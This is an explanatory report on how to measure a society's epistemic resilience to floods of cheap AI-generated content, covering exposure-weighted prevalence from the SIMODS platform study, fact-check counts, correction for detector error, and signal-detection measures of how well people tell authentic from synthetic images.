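# Measuring a society's epistemic resilience to floods of cheap synthetic content

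## What epistemic resilience means and how a flood of synthetic content could wear it down

Epistemic resilience is how well a society can still establish facts and act on them when something disrupts its supply of information. A resilient society loses little of that ability under a shock and recovers it quickly. The ability depends on mostly ordinary institutions and habits, such as news reporting, courts, scientific journals, official statistics, and asking eyewitnesses.

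Researchers have taken more interest in the subject since generative AI made synthetic content cheap to produce in bulk. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, and synthetic content is any such material that AI has generated or substantially altered. Authentic evidence is a genuine recording, photograph, document or report of something that happened. The worry about floods is that a large enough mass of synthetic content, most of it individually unremarkable, might leave people worse at telling what is true and less willing to believe authentic evidence. Much of the public discussion is instead about single convincing fakes.

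In March 2026, after the first Israeli and US strikes in the war in Iran, hundreds of AI-generated videos flooded X (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026, *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*). Hundreds of accounts, including that of Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared one that showed missiles falling on Tel Aviv. The episode shows that many fakes circulated and that one of them fooled an expert, but it would take measurement to find out whether Israelis, Iranians or anyone else ended up knowing less about the war.

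### Security, integrity and resilience

Epistemic security is the established term, and it is broader than epistemic resilience. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defined it as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, defines it more plainly as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information".

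For the 2026 report, Demos and a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute had 30 experts work through four fictional crises. In one, hostile states slowly undermine confidence in British banks, small but real thefts then look like proof of a cover-up, and a bank run follows. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes a smaller real case from 2019, when false WhatsApp rumours led Metro Bank customers to withdraw money although the bank was solvent. Scenario exercises are good for finding where a system might break, but they don't estimate how likely a break is or how bad it would be.

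Epistemic security also depends on the crises a society faces. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, identified the problem as a rising threshold, the level of epistemic security a society needs to handle those crises. If that is right, a country can fall short even while all its indicators stay flat, because the crises have become harder.

*Epistemic security*, a toolkit page from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), distinguishes information integrity, the quality of the content that circulates, from epistemic security, the stability of the system by which a society knows things. One can be strong while the other is weak, since readers may skip the rubbish that fills their feeds, and a public with clean feeds may never have faced a serious campaign of deception.

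Resilience is narrower than security because it describes a response to a shock, but the literature uses the word inconsistently. BECID's *D3.1 Conceptual and Methodological Approaches in Societal Resilience Research* (2024), a review from a Baltic centre that studies information disorder, contains two definitions. Most studies define resilience as a capacity, meaning the skills and resources people have to recognise and counter disinformation. The other definition treats it as a state in which disinformation does not reach many citizens or does not persuade those it reaches to pass it on. Neither definition requires observing a society recover from a shock.

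The best-known country comparison has the same gap. Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst, in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, scored eighteen Western democracies on structural conditions and sorted them into three groups. The Northern European countries were in the resilient group, and the United States and the polarised countries of Southern Europe were in the other two. The scores are best read as a forecast of which countries would withstand disinformation, which only an observed shock can confirm.

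### Levels and responses

An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly in the same way, so that changes in it carry information. Seger's figure that 43% of Britons believe their government is trustworthy is a level: the value of an indicator on one date. Resilience needs at least two dates and a measure of the shock between them. The shock here is a rise in exposure, which means how much synthetic content people actually see, as distinct from how much anyone produces. With I for the indicator and E for exposure, the quantities are:

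- Level: I(t), the value at time t
- Sensitivity: S = (I₀ − I_low) ÷ (E₁ − E₀)
- Recovery time: T = t_back − t_start

I₀ is the indicator's value before the flood, and I_low is its lowest value during the flood. Exposure rises from E₀ to E₁. The flood starts at t_start, and the indicator has returned to I₀ by t_back. A resilient society has a small S and a short T.

Suppose a survey team regularly shows people authentic news clips, and 80% of viewers accept them as genuine. Synthetic content then grows from 2% to 6% of what people see, acceptance drops to 72%, and ten weeks later it is back at 80%. Acceptance fell by 8 percentage points while exposure rose by 4, so sensitivity is two points lost for each extra point of exposure. Recovery time is ten weeks.

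Engineers have used this kind of curve for decades. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) describes resilience by how far a system's performance falls after a disturbance and how long it stays down. It also uses two measures that combine depth and duration. Loss is the area between the expected and actual performance curves. Overall resilience is the area under the actual curve divided by the area under the expected one, so 1 means no loss. If acceptance in the clip example drops immediately and recovers in a straight line, the loss is 40 point-weeks out of a possible 800, and overall resilience is 0.95.

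Strzoda and colleagues had a much easier task than measuring recovery in a society. They simulated wireless networks, switched off one, two or three of the four transmitters at a known second, and trained four models to label each moment as normal, degraded or recovering. On held-out network data, the models labelled the normal and degraded stages almost perfectly but scored only between 59% and 74% on the recovery stage, using a score that combines missed and false detections. Recovery tends to look like continued degradation until it is well under way, so a T reported for a country is likely to be the least reliable of the reported measures.

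Societies differ from simulated networks in two more ways that make resilience harder to measure. The simulated network has a known expected curve, whereas trust in news was drifting before generative AI existed, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the flood. A transmitter in the network also comes back on, whereas cheap synthetic content probably will not go away. If it stays, the indicator can recover only through adaptation to a higher level of exposure, and it may settle at a new level. *A 3D index for measuring economic resilience* (2022) has separate components for the speed of recovery, the gap between the levels before and after the shock, and the ability to keep adapting, which it combines into a single number. For epistemic indicators it is better to keep the components separate, since a fast return to a lower level and a slow return to the old one are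 different outcomes that call for different remedies.

### Stability at the floor

A society can appear resilient because its trust in the news is already so low that it has little room to fall. Suppose that in each of two countries, a core of 20% of people will say they trust the news whatever happens. A flood lowers trust from 60% to 48% in the first country and from 22% to 20% in the second. With equal exposure, the second country's sensitivity is one sixth of the first's, because its trust fell by two points rather than twelve. The engineers' ratio does not correct this. If trust recovers in a straight line over ten weeks, the ratio is 0.90 for the first country and 0.95 for the second.

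Dividing the drop by the distance to the floor reverses the ranking. The first country lost 12 of the 40 points it could lose, or 30%, while the second lost all the points it had left, or 100%. This correction is worth making, but it is fragile because nobody knows exactly where the floor lies, and a sampling error of one point near the floor would change the second country's loss from 100% to 50%. It is safer to choose indicators that still have room to fall, and to treat a flat line at a low level as uninformative.

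### How volume could do damage

A volume-based attack tries to mislead, distract or exhaust people through the quantity of content rather than the quality of any one item. This fits a shift that Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, see in disinformation generally, from persuading people of something to making them unsure what to believe. A flood can also happen without an attacker. People who make synthetic videos for advertising money contribute to it, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the danger to the combined effect of many deployments, none of which does much harm alone. The indicators below would respond the same way whatever the motive.

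Synthetic content could wear down epistemic resilience partly through repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and bulk production lets a claim be repeated at almost no cost. It also makes the repetition hard to spot, because one claim reworded a thousand times and posted under a thousand names looks like many people agreeing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes both the mass production of variants and the creation of personas that pass for credible witnesses. It is unclear how much of this repetition people take in, since they scroll past most of what appears in their feeds.

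A large volume of synthetic content can also crowd out reliable material, because people have limited time to read. If a feed drew at random from 100 reliable items and 100 others, half of what a reader saw would be reliable. Adding 800 unreliable synthetic items would cut that to a tenth. Ranking systems, subscriptions and habit filter what people see in real feeds, so dilution should be worst where those filters have little reliable material to pass on. Seger's account of Southport, the English town where an act of violence in July 2024 led to riots, fits this pattern. Official information came late, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in its absence.

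The third point of attack is the verifiers: fact-checkers, news desks, platform moderators and courts. Ferrara argues that abundance alone can overwhelm the first three when they work under time pressure. The simplest queueing model suggests how. If a desk can check 20 claims a day and an average of 15 arrive daily at random intervals, the average wait from arrival to verdict is about five hours. At 19 a day, the wait is a full day. At 30 a day, the backlog grows by ten claims daily and after a month amounts to fifteen days of work. An indicator of verification speed could therefore change little for years while the load rises, then worsen abruptly. In practice, desks triage by reach and ignore claims that nobody has seen. They also have AI tools of their own, which is why Ecker and colleagues count generative AI as a mitigator as well as an amplifier.

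The last mechanism is doubt that spreads to genuine evidence, which can happen even when people reason well. Suppose a viewer can only roughly tell real clips from fake ones, and a particular clip's appearance is five times as likely if it is authentic as if it is synthetic. That factor of five is a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior odds that the clip is authentic. If 2% of such clips are synthetic, the viewer should be 99.6% sure that this one is real. If 20% are, the figure falls to 95%, and if half are, to 83%, even though the clip and the viewer's ability to judge it are the same. Ferrara's paradox is the extreme case, in which societies rationally discount digital evidence altogether and establishing anything takes more effort.

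| Mechanism | Indicator that should move | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition makes falsehoods familiar | Share of people who rate a circulating false claim as true | Up |
| | Discernment, the ability to tell true from false | Down |
| Bulk crowds out reliable material | Reliable sources' share of what people see | Down |
| | Knowledge of major recent events | Down |
| Verifiers are overloaded | Time from a claim's appearance to a published verdict | Up, possibly in a jump |
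| | Share of widely seen claims that anyone checks | Down |
| Doubt spreads to genuine evidence | Share of authentic items that people accept as genuine | Down |
| | Response bias, a general lean towards answering "fake" | Up |

Repetition increases belief and doubt reduces it. Ferrara calls the two end states credulity, in which people believe convincing fabrications, and cynicism, in which they believe nothing, not even true evidence. If some people become more credulous and others more cynical, a single question about trust could show no change. This is the practical reason for measuring acceptance of true items and false items separately.

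### The liar's dividend

Doubt about genuine evidence also benefits people who want to deny it. Someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake, and a public that has learned how good fakes are will find the excuse easier to believe. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*, an article mostly about fabricated video and audio that convinces people of things that never happened. They distinguish it from a riskier tactic, in which the accused person produces doctored footage that seems to contradict the accusation.

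*Deep Fakes* argues that the liar's dividend "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". The dividend depends on awareness of fakes, which news coverage and school lessons can raise even when no more fakes are circulating. So a country could run an excellent media literacy campaign, see people get better at catching synthetic clips, and at the same time make it easier for people to deny real evidence against them. Exposure to fakes would then be the wrong variable to compare with the drop, or at least an incomplete one. Researchers have since tested Chesney and Citron's prediction in survey experiments, and the results depend on the kind of evidence the politician is denying.

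### The sceptical case

Some communication researchers think most of these fears are overblown. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued early on against fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI-made falsehoods. The fullest recent statement of this view is Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), which reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024 and found that the predicted wave of AI manipulation had not arrived.

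Their reply splits the flooding argument into premises. The first is that generative AI helps producers of misinformation more than producers of reliable material, which they grant for the sake of argument. The next is that the content reaches people and holds their attention. They see this as the main bottleneck, because attention is scarce and voters already get more messages than they can take in. The last is that the content persuades people, or at least degrades public debate. Against this, they point out that most people rely on a few sources they already trust.

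This argument rests on the claim that the people who consume most misinformation go looking for it, and that the internet already holds more of it than they can use. Extra supply changes consumption only where demand is unmet, and false stories have never been in short supply, since someone can make one by putting a new caption on an old photograph. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of lessons in AI literacy, similarly starts from the premise that online users encounter misinformation less often than people commonly assume, although public worry about it is high.

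The bottleneck argument is a strong answer to concerns about repetition and crowding out, because both need an audience. Simon and Altay allow an exception for topics on which little reliable information exists, as in Southport. The argument is weaker against the overloading of verifiers, who may have to examine a document that only a judge or an editor will ever see. It does not address the liar's dividend, but Simon and Altay argue separately that politicians have always had excuses, that partisans accept them with or without AI, and that the technology adds at most a marginal advantage. Their evidence comes from democracies, mostly Western ones, and from elections held before the video floods of 2026, so it is weaker evidence about wars and sudden emergencies.

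The sceptics are also right that some doubt is healthy. As synthetic content spreads, a person who becomes choosier about unfamiliar sources is adapting well, and Simon and Altay expect people to rely more on outlets they consider authoritative. Campante, Durante and colleagues, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, found something like this in a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, where reminding readers of the problem lowered their trust in news but raised their visits to the paper's site. In *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, which draws on interviews with 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain, participants described a brittle environment but no wholesale collapse of trust. A fall in trust is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether doubt has grown more for fakes than for authentic evidence.

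If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, consumption should not rise in step with the supply of synthetic content. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* does show a rise on TikTok, where misinformation made up about 25% of posts, weighted by how many people saw them, up from about 20% in the first round. But those figures include misinformation whether or not it was made with AI, and two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

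## Measuring how much synthetic content people see

The sensitivity formula divides the fall in an indicator by the rise in exposure, so overstating the rise tenfold makes a society look ten times more resilient than it is. This mistake is easy to make because reports of a flood may count items produced, items posted, or views received, and these numbers can differ enormously.

### Produced, posted and seen

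The most striking figures tend to be counts of how much synthetic content is produced. Rayo, in *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, reported a count of 2,089 AI-generated websites around the world that look like news pages, some of which earn advertising money. The count doesn't measure how many people read the sites. Similarly, total spending on AI-made election advertising doesn't measure exposure without data on how often voters saw the advertisements.

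A platform's share of posts can differ just as much from its share of views. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* describes the October 2025 round of SIMODS, the European project behind the TikTok figures of 20% and 25%. SIMODS collected 3.3 million posts from six platforms for that round. X supplied 44% of the posts but 4% of the views, while YouTube supplied under 2% of the posts but a quarter of the views.

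The quantity to put into the sensitivity formula is exposure-weighted prevalence:

- E = views of synthetic items ÷ views of all items

Suppose a spammer posts 300 synthetic clips that get 100 views each, on a platform where the other 700 clips are authentic and get 10,000 views each. Synthetic clips are 30% of the posts but only 0.4% of the views. If one of them then reaches three million views, the synthetic share of views rises to 30% without any new posts.

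Views are the right measure for repetition and crowding out, because both happen only when people see the content. The number of posts matters more for the load on verifiers.

View counts also measure attention poorly. Each platform sets its own rule for what counts as a view, and a video that plays while someone scrolls past may count the same as one they watch to the end. Measuring synthetic content as a share of one platform's views partly avoids this problem, because the same rule applies to all the views, but totals across platforms combine views counted under different rules.

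To calculate E properly, a researcher needs a random sample of what users saw, a view count for each item in each country, and a reliable way to tell synthetic items from authentic ones. Platforms have the first two. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request public data, and the SIMODS team asked all six platforms for 200,000 random posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied them. X refused, and TikTok and YouTube eventually opened research interfaces that allow searches but not random sampling.

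### How SIMODS samples and rates posts

Science Feedback runs SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically) with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, the monitoring group Check First and three fact-checking organisations. SIMODS covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The first wave, covered in Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, ran from 17 March to 13 April 2025, and the second ran throughout October.

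The team began with about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "migrants". The rest were ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". Searches for these keywords returned most of the posts, and a language model then filtered out sport, celebrity gossip and other irrelevant material.

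From what remained, the team drew 500 posts per platform and country. Each post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be sampled as one with 10,000. The share of sampled posts that are false therefore estimates the share of views that went to false posts. Adding up the views of the sampled posts would count popularity twice. Science Feedback reports about 34 million views for AI-made misinformation in its October sample and about 1.9 billion for the whole sample, but for this reason the ratio of the two (under 2%) does not measure exposure.

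Professional fact-checkers then rated every sampled post. One checker rated the whole national sample and a colleague independently rated a random fifth of it. In October the two agreed on 85% of the posts they both rated, and they settled the others by discussion. The project defines prevalence as:

- P = misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible posts + unverifiable posts)

Misinformation here means a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm, whether or not the poster meant to deceive. Unverifiable posts are mostly opinion. The formula leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" posts, which feed a misleading narrative without stating an outright falsehood. Adding both kinds to the top and bottom of the fraction raises TikTok's October figure from 25% to 43%.

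P is the share of misinformation among posts on five contentious topics, and most feeds contain much else. If those topics make up a tenth of what someone sees on TikTok, a P of 25% means misinformation about them fills 2.5% of that person's feed. P also depends on which posts in the sample are counted in the denominator. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, reanalysed the spring data and got 20.1% for TikTok with the project's formula, but 11.2% when they divided by all the posts the fact-checkers had rated.

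The choice of keywords probably raises P. Fact-checkers dropped any ambiguous or misinformation-related keyword if its first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation, so half of the list consists of words already known to return it. Weighting by views cannot correct this, because it applies only to the posts that the searches found. LinkedIn's very low figure may be partly because it was the only platform to supply a random sample.

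Meta lets researchers download Facebook and Instagram posts only from larger or verified accounts. An unverified Facebook page needs at least 15,000 followers or likes, and an unverified Instagram account needs at least 25,000 followers. A flood from thousands of small accounts would therefore barely appear in the downloaded data.

### Spring and October compared

In a step added for the October wave, the fact-checkers judged whether each post they had rated as misinformation contained AI-generated images or video, and whether a visible label disclosed this. The last column is the AI share multiplied by P, a rough estimate of how much of the viewing on these topics went to AI-made misinformation.

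| Platform | P, spring 2025 | P, October 2025 (95% interval) | AI-made share of October misinformation | AI-made misinformation as a share of viewing on these topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | about 8.5% | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | about 13% | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | about 11% | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
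| Instagram | about 8% | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | about 2% | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 0% | 0% |

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain TikTok's rise. Counting only that error, Amarasinghe and colleagues put the spring interval at 17.9% to 22.6%, and October's interval starts where that one ends. When they also allowed for mistakes by raters and for the choice of keywords, the spring interval widened to between 14.8% and 26.9%, which includes October's 25%. The real uncertainty about the change is probably between these two estimates, because the team used the same keyword framework in both waves, so part of the keyword error should cancel out.

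I would worry more about the data sources, because the two platforms where P rose are also the two whose sources changed. In the spring the team found TikTok and YouTube posts without using the research interfaces, and in October it added posts from those interfaces. Recomputing the October figures without the added posts would show how much of the rise remains.

The merged figures also hide differences between countries. Prevalence on TikTok in France fell from 43% in the spring to about 39% in October, while in Spain it rose from 8% to about 17%. Each country contributes the same number of posts, so Slovakia, with about five million people, counts as much as France, with about 68 million. Equal weighting suits a comparison of platforms, but the merged figures don't describe what the average person in the four countries sees.

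The two waves gave broadly similar results, which Science Feedback takes as confirmation that it is measuring structural features of the platforms. That may well be right, but repeating a method also repeats its biases, so the agreement is good evidence that the method is consistent and weak evidence that the measured level is correct.

### What the AI indicator covers

The 6% estimate for TikTok covers only synthetic misinformation. The fact-checkers did not look for AI images in posts they had rated credible or as opinion. They also left out AI-written text, because it is much harder to recognise by eye, and they will have missed some convincing fakes. The estimate may suit a study of false beliefs, but it is too narrow for a study of doubt, since harmless AI videos could also lead people to distrust what they see.

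There is no spring figure for AI either. If AI-made misinformation was around 1% of TikTok viewing on these topics in the spring, its growth would account for the whole rise in P, but if it was already at 5%, its growth would account for very little. A third wave would show a trend but could not recover the spring value.

Health was the main subject of AI-made misinformation on both video platforms, accounting for 57% of it on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. One YouTube channel consisted entirely of videos of a fictitious doctor, "Isabela Navarro", in a white coat in front of fake diplomas. In the sampled video, the avatar claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views, YouTube was paying the channel a share of advertising revenue, and no label disclosed that the doctor was synthetic.

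Only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation that the fact-checkers found carried a visible label, so measuring exposure by counting platform labels would have missed about five sixths of it. The labels are also easy to overlook. TikTok puts its label on the video, YouTube puts it in the description, and Meta shows it only when the user opens a menu.

### Shares of fact checks

Fact-checking organisations have their own counts, which are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *What's the harm?* (October 2026), by the British charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated false content makes up "nearly a quarter of everything we fact check". This is close to the 24% that SIMODS found for TikTok, but neither figure supports the other, because SIMODS sampled posts by how many people had viewed them, while Full Fact counted claims its staff chose to check.

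Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look checkable, widely shared or dangerous, so AI's share of fact-checks can differ greatly from its share of false claims in circulation. Suppose AI made 5% of those false claims and a fact-checking desk was six times as likely to pick an AI-made claim as any other. AI would then account for 24% of the desk's checks. That figure would also rise if the desk hired a specialist in synthetic video, even if what the public saw stayed the same. Each check also counts once, whether the clip had 50 views or five million.

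Full Fact's figure is more useful as a measure of fact-checkers' workload. If nearly a quarter of a desk's checks go to AI-made content, the desk has less time for other claims, however few people see the fakes.

Full Fact and the University of Westminster have also tried to assess the potential effects of individual items. For Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, they collected 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation that people across the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 94 created a substantively false understanding and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They also found that 46 had substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, while the other 66 had little or none.

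The classification uses a model that Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact checking what matters*, sets out as three questions for a fact-checker to ask in order:

1. Would the claim, if people believed it, leave them with a substantively false understanding?
2. Do enough people take it as true to cause a particular harm if they act on it?
3. Do those people have the capacity and the motivation to act, now or later if the claim is repeated?

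The number of believers needed to cause harm depends on the type of harm. One believer was enough for an attack on the Washington restaurant at the centre of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, whereas a damaging consumer boycott takes thousands. Some harms require no belief, as when a false headline gets people to click on a link that installs a virus.

Unlike a raw count of checks, the model takes account of a claim's audience and what that audience might do. A share of checks still can't be read as a share of exposure, because the 112 items are a selection, which Full Fact describes as a snapshot. The items also can't establish Full Fact's opening statement that more people in the UK are exposed to AI-made misinformation than ever before, because that would require a comparable sample from an earlier period. The ratings concern potential harm, and Cunliffe-Jones writes that they still need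 to be checked for consistency between raters and compared independently with real outcomes.

Floods are a difficult case for this model. If the 46 potentially harmful items all come from the 94 substantively false ones, as the model's first question implies, then 48 items were substantively false but had little potential for any specific harm. Under the model, each of these adds a tiny amount to people's reasons for distrusting information. A flood may consist mostly of such items, and rating items one at a time is a poor way to estimate their combined effect.

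### Correcting for detector error

Nobody can rate the text of the web by eye, so estimates at that scale depend on detectors, software that flags items it classes as synthetic. Detectors make mistakes in both directions. A detector's sensitivity is the share of synthetic items that it flags (a different quantity from S, the sensitivity of an indicator to exposure). Its specificity is the share of authentic items that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true synthetic share, the flagged share f is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

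- f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

- p = (f + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of documents, the true synthetic share is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. In a set of 1,000 documents, about 35 are synthetic. The detector catches 32 of them but also flags 48 of the 965 authentic ones, so three in five flags are false alarms. The uncorrected figure is more than double the real exposure, and the error is worst when synthetic content is rare because there are more authentic documents to misclassify.

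The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. If the developers tested the detector on 200 authentic documents and it wrongly flagged ten, they would get the 95% specificity in the example, but with so small a test the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. At 3%, the corrected share is close to 6%. At 9%, false alarms alone would produce more flags than the detector raised, and the formula returns a negative number, so the 8% would be compatible with no synthetic content at all. A published prevalence figure is therefore hard to use without the size of the validation test.

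Human raters make mistakes too, and SIMODS corrects for them in a slightly different way. For posts that two checkers had rated, the researchers calculated how often the agreed label differed from the first checker's. In Slovakia, the first checker labelled 68 posts abusive and the pair kept that label for 56. The researchers then applied the same rates of change to posts that only one person had rated. This works because the doubly rated posts are a random part of the same sample, so the researchers don't need to use error rates from elsewhere.

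When Amarasinghe and colleagues applied a similar method to the spring data, the estimated prevalence of synthetic content rose from 6.8% to 8.3% on YouTube and from 16.0% to 21.3% on Facebook in France. The method doesn't correct mistakes that both checkers make. Public accusations are much less reliable than either checker, and a study in Sudan found that people suspected more synthetic content than there was.

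Detectors also go out of date, which can make measured exposure fall while actual exposure rises. If the true share doubles from 3.5% to 7% in a year while newer generators cut the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 40%, the flagged share falls from 8% to about 7.5%. To avoid this error, a monitoring team has to retest the detector in every wave on recent synthetic and authentic items. It also has to sample those items by views, as SIMODS samples its posts, so that the error rates apply to the content people see.

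## Measuring whether people still believe authentic evidence

People, like detectors, make two kinds of mistakes: they accept fakes and reject authentic items. A test that scores them only on fakes misses the second kind. Someone who calls every image fake would score 100% on it, and so would a society that had stopped believing photographs altogether.

Overall accuracy can mislead because it depends on the share of items that are synthetic. When 5% of the images are synthetic, a viewer who never suspects anything gets 95% right. When half are synthetic, that viewer gets 50% right. A viewer who calls everything fake also gets 50%, despite believing none of the authentic images.

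### Calculating discernment and response bias

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell real from fake and which answer they lean towards. Psychologists and engineers developed it in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Pollsters now use it too. Ipsos' *Decoding Misinformation* (2025), for example, applies it to judgements of real and fake headlines.

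The theory assumes that every image gives a viewer some impression of artificiality. Synthetic images give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the viewer answers "AI" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Discernment (d') is the distance between the two averages. Response bias (c) is how far the threshold sits from the midpoint between them. With "AI" as the signal, the calculation runs as follows:

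1. The hit rate H is the share of synthetic images that viewers call AI.
2. The false-alarm rate F is the share of authentic images that viewers call AI.
3. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.
4. d' = z(H) − z(F)
5. c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A d' of 0 means viewers cannot tell the images apart. With equal numbers of real and AI images and no bias, a d' of 1 corresponds to 69% correct answers and a d' of 2 to 84%. A negative c means viewers lean towards answering "AI", and a positive c means they lean towards "real". The signs swap if the researchers treat "real" as the signal, so comparing two values of c requires knowing which signal was used for each.

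In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, a preregistered experiment (one whose researchers filed their plan in advance), 1,800 participants judged political images. The researchers had taken 40 images from social media, half of them AI-generated and half authentic, and balanced them between pro-Democrat and pro-Republican ones. Participants judged 81.81% of the AI images and 64.14% of the authentic photos correctly. H is therefore 0.818, and F is 1 − 0.641, or 0.359:

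- d' = 0.908 − (−0.362) = 1.27
- c = −½ × (0.908 − 0.362) = −0.27

Participants could tell the images apart moderately well, but they leaned towards suspicion and called 58.83% of all images AI when only half were. They correctly identified 82% of the AI images but also rejected more than a third of the genuine photographs, so the 82% alone would give too favourable a picture of how well the public copes with fakes.

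These values come from rates pooled over all participants, which can understate individual ability. Suppose one viewer has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, while another has rates of 50% and 2%. Each has a d' of 2.05, but their pooled rates of 74% and 26% give a d' of only 1.29, because pooling makes their different thresholds look like lower skill.

Calculating d' for each person avoids this, but z is infinite for a perfect score. Researchers therefore adjust perfect scores, and the choice of adjustment matters a lot when each person sees few items. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) describes a common fix, which subtracts half a response from a perfect score. With 27 possible hits, that turns 100% into 98.1%. With four synthetic and four authentic items, it would turn 100% into 87.5% and give a viewer who made no mistakes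 a d' of 2.3. Replacing 100% with 99% and 0% with 1% would give the same viewer a d' of 4.7.

### What happens when fakes are rare

Most people don't see anything close to an even mix of real and synthetic images. Suppose 5% of the images in a feed are synthetic and people judge images as the 1,800 participants did. Of every 1,000 images, 50 are synthetic, and viewers call 41 of them AI. They also call 341 of the 950 real images AI, so 89% of the images they call AI (341 of 382) are real.

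The best threshold also depends on what share of the images are synthetic. When half were, participants' lean towards "AI" barely lowered their accuracy, which was 73.0%, compared with 73.7% for an unbiased viewer with the same d'. In the 5% feed, participants with the same error rates would get 65% right, the unbiased viewer would still get 73.7%, and a viewer who called every image authentic would get 95%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a sensible viewer of a mostly authentic feed should have a clearly positive c, so a c of zero is not a neutral benchmark for everyday life.

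People may adjust their threshold to the mix of authentic and synthetic images they see, in which case the 89% is too high. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photo IDs, found that participants made more errors on whichever type of ID, genuine or fake, was rarer, both when one in five was fake and when four in five were. If viewers of a real feed behave the same way, they will miss more synthetic images than laboratory participants do and doubt fewer authentic ones.

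Participants who aren't told what share of the images is synthetic may still assume a share. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), people saw 20 images, about ten of them synthetic, and the researchers noted that anyone who assumed a 50-50 chance would label around ten as fake. An unsure participant may split their answers evenly for this reason alone, whatever they believe about images outside the laboratory.

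Asking people whether evidence is authentic can make them suspicious of it. In *Deepfake Detection With and Without Content Warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) found that 32.9% of people shown a deepfake video without a warning noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of people shown only authentic videos. When the researchers warned people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, 21.6% selected only the deepfake, and everyone else wrongly selected at least one genuine video.

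The bias also changes during a test. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants initially called images fake 63% of the time, but this bias shrank after a few images. Two surveys drawing on the same set of images could therefore report different levels of doubt just because one showed each person five images and the other showed twenty.

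### How far the results differ between studies

Studies do not consistently find that people lean towards suspicion. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested Americans on a mix of viral and other images, and the untrained group leaned towards "real". So did the participants in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), who judged everyday and special scenes. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, used a single news photograph and a closely matched AI version. The table applies the formulas above to each study's average rates.

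| Images | Synthetic images judged correctly | Authentic images judged correctly | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political images from social media | 82% | 64% | 1.27 | −0.27 |
| Viral and other images, untrained viewers | 61% | 84% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Everyday scenes | 58% | 80% | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| Special scenes | 40% | 79% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| One news photo and its AI version, no labels | 46% | 53% | −0.04 | 0.09 |

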